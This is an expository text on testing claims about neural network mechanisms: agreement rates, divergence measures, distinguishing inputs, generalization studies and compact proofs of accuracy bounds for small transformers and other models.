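Once a claim gives an exact output for every input in its scope, a researcher can run the algorithm and the model on unseen inputs and measure their agreement rate, the share of inputs on which they give the same output. The harder part is choosing inputs on which a wrong algorithm would be likely to fail, because two quite different algorithms often agree on most inputs.

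### Agreement includes the model's mistakes

Let $a$ be the overall agreement rate, $m$ the model's accuracy, $a_R$ the agreement rate on inputs that the model gets right, and $a_W$ the rate on inputs that it gets wrong. Then

$$a = m\,a_R + (1-m)\,a_W.$$

A program that always gives the correct answer has $a_R = 1$ and $a_W = 0$, so its agreement rate is $m$, however the model works inside. A claimed algorithm therefore has to do better than the model's own accuracy before its agreement rate counts for much. (If the model makes no mistakes, no algorithm can, which is the problem with perfect models described earlier.)

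Suppose a model is right on 920 of 1,000 inputs. The claimed algorithm gives the same output as the model on 905 of these and on 45 of the 80 errors, so the agreement rate is 95%. A program that always gave the right answer would agree with the model on 92%. With ten possible answers, picking a wrong one at random would match only about 9 of the 80 errors. The 45 matched errors are therefore better evidence for the claim than the 905 matched correct answers, and a researcher should report the two figures separately.

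Agreement can also be high because one answer is common. If a model answers "true" on 90% of inputs, an unrelated algorithm that also answers "true" on 90% of inputs will agree with it on 82%.

### Comparing probabilities as well as top answers

The agreement rate uses only the token with the highest logit. On the sequence *c a d b a*, the induction head described earlier raised the logit of *d* by 0.974 and the other three by almost nothing. If those are the full logits, the model gives *d* a probability of 47%. If the head copied ten times as strongly, the probability would be 99.98%. The model would predict *d* in both cases, so the rule "predict the token that followed last time" would agree with it in both. A claim must include the size of the OV entries to distinguish the two cases.

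To compare whole distributions, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

which is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are the same. The order matters. If the rule gives *d* with certainty and the model gives it 47%, then $D(\text{rule}\,\|\,\text{model}) = -\log 0.47 \approx 0.76$. The divergence the other way round is infinite, because the rule gives zero probability to tokens that the model considers possible. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average $R$:

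$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,R) + \tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,R).$$

It can't exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and in this example it is 0.23.

Gibson and colleagues used the first measure to compare their Markov-chain models with the four candidate predictors. They averaged the divergence from predictor to model over all positions in a sequence, giving equal weight to sequences from training chains and from new ones. This showed which predictor a model resembled at each point in training. With many training chains, though, a model could look close to two predictors at once, because both gave nearly equal probabilities to all ten states.

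Suppose one predictor gives 14% to the first of ten states and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, while a second predictor does the same but gives the 14% to the second state. Their top answers always differ, but the divergence between them is only 0.017, so a model that matched one perfectly would also look very close to the other. A researcher should therefore calculate how far apart the predictors are before interpreting the model's distance from either.

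### Why a high overall rate can hide a wrong rule

Suppose two rival rules give the same output on 900 of 1,000 test inputs. The results for the claimed rule and its rival might look like this:

| Inputs | Number | Claimed rule matches the model | Rival matches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules give the same output | 900 | 890 | 890 |
| Rules give different outputs | 100 | 40 | between 0 and 60 |
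| All | 1,000 | 930 | between 890 and 950 |

The claimed rule matches the model on 93% of inputs overall, but the 890 matches in the first row support the rival equally. Where the two rules differ, the claimed rule matches the model only 40% of the time. If the task has just two possible outputs, the rival must match on the other 60 inputs, which makes it the better description of the model. With more outputs, the model may follow neither rule.

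If two rules differ on a share $d$ of the inputs, their rates of agreement with the model can't differ by more than $d$, and $d can be very small. For example, one version of induction looks up the first occurrence of the current token, and another looks up the most recent earlier occurrence. Both output a special symbol if the token has not occurred before. Of the 100,000 sequences of length 5 over ten tokens, the two versions give the same output on 95,860, including 65,610 where both output the special symbol. A researcher who claimed the wrong version would find 95.9% agreement with a model that follows the other one perfectly.

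### Making distinguishing inputs and fixing the pass mark

A random test of 1,000 such sequences would contain only about 41 distinguishing inputs, meaning inputs on which the two versions give different outputs. The simplest way to get more is to run both versions on many random sequences and keep the ones where their outputs differ. About 24,000 random sequences would yield 1,000 distinguishing inputs. The researcher doesn't run the model while selecting inputs, so the selection reveals nothing about its answers. If distinguishing inputs are too rare to find this way, the researcher can construct them. Here, that means putting different tokens after two occurrences of the same token and then ending the sequence with that token.

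The two versions of induction differ on the 4,140 selected sequences, and on 3,420 of these one version predicts an immediate repeat of the current token. On *a a d b a*, for example, the first-occurrence version predicts another *a*. A model that had only learned to avoid repeats would match or miss the versions' predictions on these inputs because of that habit. The other 720 sequences, such as *a d a b a*, don't have this problem, so it makes sense to score them separately.

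Inputs that distinguish the two versions of induction may also be unlike anything in training. If no token occurred more than twice in any training sequence, both versions gave the same outputs on all the training data. The test then shows which version the model follows on new inputs, but not which one it used in training.

The researcher should set the pass mark before running the model. It could require the model to give the claimed algorithm's output on at least 95% of 1,000 distinguishing inputs, and on at least 90% at every length tested. The plan should also state how to treat inputs on which the model matches neither candidate, so that the researcher isn't tempted to dismiss them as noise. A small test can't establish a high agreement rate, because an algorithm that agrees with the model on only 95% of inputs would still match it on 59 random inputs in a row about 5% of the time.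 Showing a rate above 95% with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 59 matches in a row.

Someone who has not fixed a threshold in advance can at least repeat the analysis over a wide range of thresholds to show that the result doesn't depend on which one is chosen.

### Predicting failures from the weights

The most convincing predictions are those that nobody would make from the task alone. One experimenter obtained two such predictions from small attention-only models with four heads per layer. The models trained on 24-letter sequences, each a random six-letter block repeated four times. One model had two layers, and another had a single layer with "smeared" keys, which make induction possible in one layer by mixing each position's key with the previous position's key.

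The experimenter first examined the direct path from the current token to the output, the table $W_U W_E$. The sum of its eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their absolute values, is near 1 if the path promotes the current letter and near −1 if it suppresses it. This ratio was close to −1 in every model, which makes sense because a letter in a random block follows itself only once in 26 times. It implies that the models should do badly on blocks such as *AABBCC*. These blocks are valid training data, but only one random block in 17,576 has this form, so a random test set would contain very few of them. On these blocks, the average loss rose from 1.24 to 2.31 in the one-layer model and from 1.40 to 2.31 in the two-layer model.

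The second prediction distinguished the two models. From the attention patterns, the experimenter concluded that the two-layer model suppresses the last four to six letters and copies the earliest instance of the next letter, while the one-layer model mostly copies a recent instance. Training data can't show this difference, because all the blocks in a sequence are the same. The experimenter therefore gave both models two different blocks, such as *XYZRST* followed by *ABCDEF*, and measured the loss on two possible continuations:

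| Continuation | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| First block, twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Second block, twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Each model had the lower loss on the continuation that the experimenter had predicted for it, though the difference was slight for the one-layer model. The two-layer model's loss of 6.42 is nearly twice the 3.26 that guessing evenly among 26 letters would give. If the experimenter supplied the correct letters one at a time, as is usual, then *B* had already followed *A* in the input, and the model still gave *B* a very low probability. So the model does not do ordinary induction on these inputs, even though it has the two layers that induction needs.

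The model didn't need induction for the training task. In every training sequence, the next letter is the same as the one five places before the current letter, so a rule that uses only position is always right after the first block. The experimenter was less confident about the two-layer account than about the others and didn't turn it into a program, so it has no agreement rate. Still, both predictions could easily have been wrong.

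### Good fits that did not carry over

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed that agreement on familiar inputs can be misleading. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head and one feed-forward block per layer, to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The first layer seemed to calculate the nesting depth at each position, and the second to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The researchers then simplified the second layer using common interpretability methods and measured how often the simplified model made the same prediction as the original.

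One simplification kept only the four strongest of the 32 dimensions in the vectors that determine attention. The simplified and original models agreed almost 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, but much less often on strings with new patterns. The original model was nearly perfect on the new patterns, so the simplified model would have predicted failures that didn't happen. The simplification preserved whether the nesting depth was odd or even but blurred finer differences, and the resulting model tended to attend to brackets an even number of levels away from the right one.

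Another simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, which is the literal reading of "the head attends to the most recent unmatched bracket". It matched the original on every test set except strings with deeper nesting than in training, where it did slightly better than the original, which scored about 75%. The original often gave the right bracket the highest weight but also gave too much weight to others. A description that leaves out the size of the attention scores can't predict such errors.

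The same team also studied four-layer models of computer code. When they simplified one head that appeared to do induction, agreement with the original model on repeated words fell to 75% for Java, the training language, and to as low as 61% for unfamiliar languages. These figures cover only characters that the original model predicted correctly, and agreement was lower overall on those it got wrong. Friedman and colleagues suggest that building the simplification from more varied data might narrow the gap in some cases. It might not help with features that are weak in the model's vectors but matter on unusual inputs.

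A model can also stop following the intended procedure on new inputs. Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Attend or Perish*, fine-tuned language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on tasks with a known step-by-step solution. For each output token, they also recorded which earlier tokens the solution has to read. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta:

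| Task | Training inputs | New inputs | Correct on familiar kinds | Correct on new kinds | Tokens correct on new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 1–10 characters | 11–50 characters | 95.8% | 53.8% | 96.2% |
| Add two numbers | 1–4 digits | 5–10 digits | 96.9% | 1.6% | 64.8% |
| Translate symbols with a given table | 5 symbols | 10–20 symbols | 94.0% | 0.5% | 65.3% |
| Track two one-bit registers | 10 commands | 11–100 commands | 100% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

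On familiar lengths, the claim "the model reverses the string" would match the model's output about 96% of the time, but on longer strings it is wrong almost half the time. The last column shows that the unit of comparison also matters, because the claim would still score 96.2% if tested one token at a time. The contrast was sharper for a model with the same architecture trained from scratch in an earlier version of *Attend or Perish*. It learned to count upwards from small numbers with 100% accuracy but scored 0% on larger ones, and the share of its attention on the necessary tokens dropped from 41% to 15%.

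Spiegel and colleagues attribute the failures to attention. In one head that did the right lookup on short strings, they found that attention stayed sharp on longer strings but moved to a distant, irrelevant token. Adding attention to the necessary tokens in selected heads raised accuracy on longer inputs by up to 90 percentage points. Because this intervention supplies the location of the answer, it mainly shows that the rest of the model can use the right token once attention reaches it. They also tuned the number of heads and the strength of the intervention to get the largest improvement, so 90 points is a best case. The models still clearly fail on longer strings, so researchers need to specify the lengths at which any claim about these models holds.

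### Two rules for brackets and 270 models

Li and colleagues tried to predict what a model would do on new inputs using only its attention on familiar ones. Their bracket task has two candidate rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The string "())(" satisfies the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

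In the training data, half of the strings satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and half satisfied neither, so a model could classify every training string correctly using either rule. The 1,000 new strings all had equal counts but bad nesting. They are distinguishing inputs because the counting rule accepts them and the nesting rule rejects them.

The team trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers and two or four heads per layer. All had feed-forward layers. The models also differed in weight decay (a training setting that shrinks unneeded weights), random starting weights and the order of the training data. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 models accepted everything, as the counting rule does, and 61 of these had one layer. Another 28 models, all with two or three layers, rejected at least 90% of the new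 strings, but only three of them rejected every one. Many of the rest fell in between.

The test cannot distinguish a model that checks nesting from one that rejects anything unusual. Every properly nested string has equal counts, so the nesting rule rejects every string on which the two rules disagree. Li and colleagues note that models tend to reject the new strings early in training, probably because the rejected strings in the training data are so varied.

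**Heads that track violations.** A position violates the nesting rule if the string up to and including that position has more closing than opening brackets. In "())(", only the third bracket does. Li and colleagues looked at each head's attention from the marker at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. They say that a head tracks violations on a string if some threshold puts its attention to every violation on one side and its attention to every other bracket on the other. They call it a hierarchical head if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets.

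Hierarchical heads appeared only in the second and third layers, and nearly all were of two types. Violation-detecting heads attend to the violations. Sign-matching heads attend to the violations if the last bracket is one, and to the other brackets if it isn't. The new strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the last bracket is never a violation and a sign-matching head should attend to the other brackets. Among models with hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type.

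Li and colleagues predicted that, among the 180 models with two or three layers, those with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. They counted a model as following the rule if it rejected more than half of the new strings. By this measure, 96% of the models with a hierarchical head followed the rule, and 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head. The head is therefore a good sign that a model follows the rule, but its absence is much weaker evidence that a model doesn't.

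The researchers then tested the method on models they had set aside. The score is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that does not, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
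| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The right-hand column is the fairer test of the heads. The random groups include one-layer models, which are easy to classify because they never have hierarchical heads and never follow the nesting rule. But the comparison with the training settings in that column is not very informative. All models in a held-out group have the same depth and weight decay, so their settings differ only in the number of heads, which Li and colleagues found had no detectable effect on the rule.

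The second row uses simple statistics about attention, such as the largest weight and where in the string the attention is centred, and ignores nesting. These statistics predicted the rule at least as well as the hierarchical heads did. The experiment shows that attention on familiar inputs carries information about behaviour on new ones, but it is weaker evidence that the researchers' idea of what the heads do explains this link.

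The prediction is also about which rule a model's answers match more often, not its answer to each string. If a model rejects 60% of the new strings, the prediction counts as correct, even though the model agrees with the nesting rule on only 60% of them.

Eighteen models gave nearly identical answers on the new strings. They accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one and rejected it otherwise, a rule that nobody had listed. Their accuracy by the nesting rule's standard was about 55%, because about 55% of the new strings start with a closing bracket. On a scale from counting to nesting, this score would wrongly suggest a mixture of the two.

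On familiar strings, this first-symbol rule would be right only about 75% of the time, while the models scored at least 99%, so they must have used something else there. All 18 models had one layer and had trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that later learning overrides it only on familiar strings. Many other one-layer models seemed to pass through a similar stage and then leave it, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Comparing the models' answers string by string revealed the rule. In a task with only two outputs, a researcher who looked only at agreement rates with the listed candidates would miss such a rule.

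To test whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict, Li and colleagues forced all heads to attend equally to every earlier position. Models with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the new strings, as expected if these heads help apply the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads rejected more, so their heads had been counteracting the rule, even though models with such heads are more likely to follow it. Changing one head at a time, or using average attention patterns instead of equal weights, gave similar results.

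This result holds only when Li and colleagues classify the heads by what they do on the new strings. When they classify them by what they do on familiar strings, as they did to make the predictions, removing the attention patterns tends to weaken the nesting rule for both types. One reason is that a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings switch to favouring violations on new ones. The finding therefore shows that a pattern can correlate with a rule across many models and still hinder it inside them, but not that the heads behind the original predictions usually oppose the rule.

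The team repeated the study with 79 larger, six-layer models that turned English statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front starts with "Doesn't", and one that moves the main verb's auxiliary starts with "Does". Both rules fit the familiar sentences. In 59 models, at least one head in the first three layers attended strongly to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. Of these models, 76% followed the main-auxiliary rule on new sentences, and 85% of all the models that followed it had such a head. This implies that about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule, so predicting it for every model would have been right 67% of the time. Knowing that a model has such a head improves on that only modestly. The difference between models with and without such a head persisted over a wide range of thresholds, and removing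 the heads' attention patterns changed almost nothing.

### Prediction without a mechanism

Li and colleagues defend their approach by appealing to instrumentalism, an old position in the philosophy of science which holds that a theory only has to predict what we observe. Realists, by contrast, hold that the entities in a good theory, such as quarks, exist. For an instrumentalist, a hierarchical head is useful if it helps us predict how the model will behave, even if removing it has no effect or the opposite effect. Similarly, red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers, and a doctor can use this without knowing the cause.

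They add that the results of causal experiments can also fail to carry over to new data. Removing attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly matter.

This defence works well for someone who has to choose among many models trained in similar ways. But a correlation doesn't show when it will stop holding. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads could be a side effect of learning the nesting rule. If so, changing the training data or the architecture might produce models that have one without the other. The lower scores on unseen training settings show that even a modest change can weaken the prediction. Knowing the mechanism gives some indication of when a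 model will fail. In the earlier example of finding the largest digit, the size of the attention scores showed how many eights it takes to outweigh a 9.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example is a translation model trained on text in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish could respond to doctors or to men. Both readings fit the training data and predict the same effect from intervening on the neuron on that data. Telling them apart requires new inputs for which their predictions differ, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor. On this view, a claim needs both causal tests and predictions on distinguishing inputs, because neither can replace the other.

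Some direct evidence also suggests that causes make better predictors. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether an eight-billion-parameter language model would answer a question correctly. Their best method takes the internal value that a known mechanism computes on a new question, inserts it into the model's processing of familiar questions, and checks whether the answers change as expected from the mechanism.

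In one task, the model had to say whether a price lies between two bounds. On familiar questions, the causal method scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on the model's internal vectors at the last token, without regard to what causes the answer, scored 0.96. When the currency format changed, the causal method dropped to 0.86 and the classifier to 0.63. Across ten such changes in five tasks, the causal method did best in eight. Similarly, *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) ranked 48 image classifiers by how well they would be expected to do on new styles of picture. Rankings based on similarity between internal circuits were more accurate than those based on similarity between activations (a rank correlation of 0.88 against 0.58).

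These studies don't refute Li and colleagues, because they predict different things. Huang, Tao and colleagues predict individual answers from one model whose mechanism earlier research had at least partly identified. They found little advantage on a broad exam where the mechanism is mostly unknown. Li and colleagues predict the general behaviour of many models without knowing how any of them works. A correlation across 270 models can suggest which algorithm one of them uses, but a claim about that model's mechanism still needs evidence from inside the model.

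## Proving agreement over every input instead of a sample

Evidence from inside a model can also support conclusions about inputs that nobody has run. A sampled test can't rule out mismatches on the inputs it leaves out. If a claimed algorithm and a model give the same output on 10,000 random inputs, the researcher can be 95% confident that they differ on less than about 0.03% of all inputs, since $(1-0.0003)^{10{,}000}$ is about 5%. Counting the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten is a task with ten billion possible inputs, so that limit still allows about three million mismatches. Doubling the sample only halves the limit. Getting it below one mismatch would take 30 billion random samples, three times the number of possible inputs.

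One of the Transformer Programs that Lee and colleagues studied failed on 42 of 335,922 inputs. A random sample of 10,000 would have had a 29% chance of missing all 42. They searched for errors with a formal verifier, which looks for inputs that violate a stated specification, and then ran the program on each counterexample to confirm it.

Running the model on every input is the simplest proof of agreement, and on a small enough task it is also the best. For larger tasks, some researchers have looked for proofs that use knowledge of the model's mechanism to cover many inputs at once.

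### Accuracy bounds computed from the weights

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed such proofs for attention-only models with one layer and one head. The models read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The team trained 151 of them from different seeds, each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the 16,777,216 possible lists. The models average 99.92% accuracy.

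These models work much like the earlier example of finding the largest digit. The attention score rises by about 1.24 from each number to the next higher one, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the one below it. The head attends from the final position, and the number there hardly affects this pattern. The OV table copies whatever the head attends to, except for roughly the seven smallest numbers. Position vectors and the direct path contribute very little.

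Each proof consists of a calculation that takes the model's weights and returns a number $b$, and a mathematical argument that the accuracy of any model with this architecture is at least the $b$ calculated from its weights. A mistaken account of the mechanism can therefore make the bound low, but it can't make it false. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The same kind of proof would bound the agreement rate if the claimed algorithm's output replaced the correct answer.

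The argument assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Gross and colleagues leave this gap to future work.

### From 16.8 million lists to 179,000 cases

Their second-longest proof shows how the method works. Take a list whose largest number is $m$ and whose final number is $q$. For a wrong answer $u$, let $\Delta_u$ be the logit of $u$ minus the logit of $m$. The model is right if $\Delta_u$ is negative for every $u$. With one layer and one head, $\Delta_u$ has three parts:

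$$\Delta_u = d + \sum_i A_i\, w_i + \sum_i A_i\, v(t_i)$$

Here $A_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$, $d$ comes from the direct path, $w_i$ from the position vector at $i$, and $v(t_i)$ from the token there.

The first part depends only on $q$, $m$ and $u$, so the calculation reads it from a table. The second is a weighted average of the $w_i$, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the proof uses that value instead. This loosens the bound only slightly because the position terms are small.

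The third part is harder, because it depends on all four numbers at once. Suppose that $c$ of the first three positions hold numbers other than $m$, with attention scores $a_1, \dots, a_c$ and values $v_1, \dots, v_c$. If position doesn't affect attention, the third part is

$$\frac{R + \sum_{j} e^{a_j} v_j}{S + \sum_{j} e^{a_j}},$$

where $R$ and $S$ collect the terms for $q$ and the copies of $m$. Now replace all $c$ numbers by copies of just one of them, the $j$th. The fraction becomes

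$$\frac{R + c\,e^{a_j} v_j}{S + c\,e^{a_j}}.$$

Doing this for each $j$ gives $c$ fractions. The sum of their numerators divided by the sum of their denominators is the original fraction, so the original can't exceed the largest of them. For example, if the model passes the check on 50, 12, 12, 20 and on 50, 37, 37, 20, it must also be right on 50, 12, 37, 20. Gross and colleagues allow for the small effect of position on attention by assuming the worst order of the numbers.

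It is therefore enough to check lists that contain $m$, $q$ and at most one other number. There are about 179,000 of these, ignoring order. For given values of $m$, $q$ and $c$, suppose $n$ values of the other number pass the check. The model is then right on all $\binom{3}{c}\,n^c$ lists whose remaining numbers come from those $n$ values. Adding up these counts and dividing by $64^4$ gives the bound.

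The bound averages 95.3% across the 151 models. The calculation takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than the $2^{47}$ needed to run every input.

Part of the lost accuracy comes from how the proof groups lists. Suppose the maximum is 50, the final number is 20, and only the check on 50, 49, 49, 20 fails. The proof must then leave out every list that has exactly one 50, ends in 20, and has a 49 in at least one of the other two positions. There are 297 such lists, although the model may be wrong on only three of them. The model is also weakest when the other numbers are close to the maximum. In a list of one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only about 53% of the attention.

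### Shorter proofs give looser bounds

| What the proof uses | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The output on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| The separation into attention, copying and direct path | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also the patterns inside the tables | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same patterns, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs rely on more of the claimed mechanism. Because attention to a number rises steadily with its size, one worst-case check can cover all numbers far enough below the maximum. The proof then counts lists whose next-largest number is closer to the maximum as errors, even if the model gets them right.

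The averaging trick also tightens the lower bound when two terms depend on the same token. Suppose the terms are 10 and 0 for one token, and 0 and 10 for another. Their sum is always 10, but minimizing each term separately gives a lower bound of 0. Adding the second term's average for each token to the first term before minimizing raises the bound to 10. In these models, this step doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

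Proofs of this kind become more useful as inputs get longer. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, testing every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations. The 95.3% proof, adapted to this length, guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% and ran in under two minutes.

The attention table is a product of four matrices, each with one dominant component plus some apparent noise. Gross and colleagues tried keeping only the dominant components and assuming that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

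### Why a bound can be loose

A bound of 70% for a model that is right 99.92% of the time could mean that the account of its mechanism is partly wrong, or only that the proof discards too much. Much of the gap here is due to the proof, since a longer one guarantees 95.3% for the same models. The bound also depends on how well the account fits the model. Among proofs that treat the attention table as a single component, the bound was higher for models whose table was closer to a single component. In the clearest case, this explained about 40% of the variation between models.

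The evidence for an explanation is that it greatly reduces the computation needed to prove a tight bound. A tight bound alone isn't enough, because running every input gives a perfect bound without explaining anything.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used this standard to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer and no attention to combine two permutations of five objects. Earlier researchers had observed that each neuron responds almost equally to all permutations within certain classes, called cosets. A proof based on that observation gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. A proof based on Wu and colleagues' more detailed account, which also specifies how the neurons fit together, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. It took 0.75 seconds,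 compared with 2.20 seconds for running a network on all 14,400 pairs.

For most of the other networks, the new account also gave a bound of 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit their account. Excluding these raised the average bound from 50.4% to 91.7%, so most of the failed proofs reflected real gaps in the explanation. But the coset observation also had a bound of 0%, even though it was correct but incomplete. Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a poor bound is not strong evidence against one.

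Feed-forward layers make compact proofs harder. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers with constant attention that add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. They found that the feed-forward layer approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the layer's error without running all 3,481 pairs, in time proportional to the layer's number of parameters. They count a bound as informative if the relative error is below 100%, which is a lenient standard.

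*BlockCert* (2025) applies a related idea to language models with up to three billion parameters, replacing their blocks with approximations and carrying the error forward. If block $i$ adds an error of at most $\varepsilon_i$ and can magnify an incoming error by at most $L_i$, then the total error $e_i$ satisfies

$$e_{i+1} \le L_i\, e_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

If each of twelve blocks can double the incoming error and add 0.01 (invented values), the upper limit on the error after the last block is about 41. Worst-case errors therefore build up across layers much as they do across the four matrices.

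Another approach, used in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), is to have a solver check whether part of a transformer makes the same decisions as a symbolic program on every input in a declared set. If it doesn't, the solver returns a counterexample. One version of the method first replaces the attention mechanism with the program, so the result applies to the altered model rather than the one that training produced. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), compact proofs and a related method that searches for circuits with provable guarantees still work only on small models.

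### Estimating accuracy more cheaply than by sampling

A researcher who wants an accurate estimate instead of a guarantee doesn't have to assume that errors combine in the worst way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC challenges researchers to make such an estimate of a model's accuracy by deducing it from the weights, at least as precisely as random sampling would with the same amount of computation.

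Sampling is a strong baseline for estimating a model's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 95.3%, an estimate from 10,000 random inputs has a typical error of $\sqrt{0.953 \times 0.047 / 10{,}000}$, or about 0.2 percentage points. To match sampling, a method that uses the weights must get an error this small with no more computation than 10,000 runs of the model. The error must be averaged over several versions of the model, since a single estimate could be close by luck.

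The models form four families, one for each task. The family ARC has studied longest consists of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time, update a stored vector, and have no attention. ARC says the collection also includes transformers, but doesn't specify in its post which of the other three families use attention. ARC's findings so far therefore show how hard small models are to explain in general, but provide little evidence about attention.

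The smallest model that ARC describes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. The difference between its two output scores is a linear function of the inputs, $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, in each of six regions. In four regions, the relative size of the coefficients guarantees a correct answer. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$, so the model is wrong only when the inputs are almost equal. This gives an error rate of about 1 in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

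ARC also has a stricter test for full understanding, called surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, how surprising each fact used in the explanation was and how surprising the model's accuracy remains afterwards. The total should not exceed the bits of optimization used to select the model. The explanation of the 10-parameter model comes to about 40 bits, including about 22 for the nearly equal coefficients. ARC considers it plausible that training used that many bits of optimization.

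A model with 32 parameters reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC's estimate for it roughly matches sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the model. The next model ARC has studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do, including one that stores the largest number seen before the latest input and another that stores how much the latest input raised that maximum. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that ARC could not untangle.

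These findings helped ARC build a better model by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But that model doesn't explain the trained one, and for the 432-parameter model, ARC has no estimate that is competitive with sampling. ARC would consider such an estimate a major research breakthrough.

### Theorems about longer inputs

All these bounds and estimates apply to inputs of a fixed length. Showing that the distinct-symbols model is right on all ten billion inputs would prove nothing about sequences of eleven symbols. Other theorems show when behaviour on short inputs determines behaviour on long ones.

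In *Learning What's Missing*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied the set-complement task, in which a model reads a sequence of different tokens and has to give equal probability to every token absent from it. Their theorem covers attention-only models with one layer, one head and no position vectors, and assumes the head attends equally to all positions. They say that a model has precision $g$ at a given length if all absent tokens have the same logit and this logit exceeds that of every present token by more than $g$. The theorem states that a model with precision $g$ at lengths 1 and 2 that also meets a balance condition has precision $2g/s$ at every length $s$ from 3 up to one less than the vocabulary size.

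The reason is that each token suppresses its own logit by some amount $w$, and the head divides this among $s$ positions. Under the conditions at lengths 1 and 2, the absent tokens lead an earlier token in the sequence by $w/s$. They lead the final token by $\beta + w/s$, where $\beta$ is an extra amount that doesn't shrink with length. The balance condition requires the lead at length 1, which is $\beta + w$, to be less than $2g$. At length 2 the lead over the final token exceeds $g$, so

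$$2\beta + w > 2g > \beta + w,$$

and $\beta$ must be positive. It follows that $s\beta + w > 2g$, which gives the stated precision after division by $s$.

The conclusion can fail without the balance condition. For example, with $g = 1$, $\beta = -0.5$ and $w = 3.2$, the model has the required precision at lengths 1 and 2, but its lead over the final token shrinks to 0.03 at length 6 and turns negative at length 7.

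Even if a model meets all the conditions, its predictions become less certain on longer inputs. With $g = 10$, the theorem guarantees a lead of only 1 at length 20, where an absent token may be just 2.7 times as likely as a present one. The theorem also requires exactly equal logits for all absent tokens, but in a trained model they will be only approximately equal. Zsámboki and colleagues therefore describe an ideal that training may approach, and applying their result to a trained model requires accounting for the difference.

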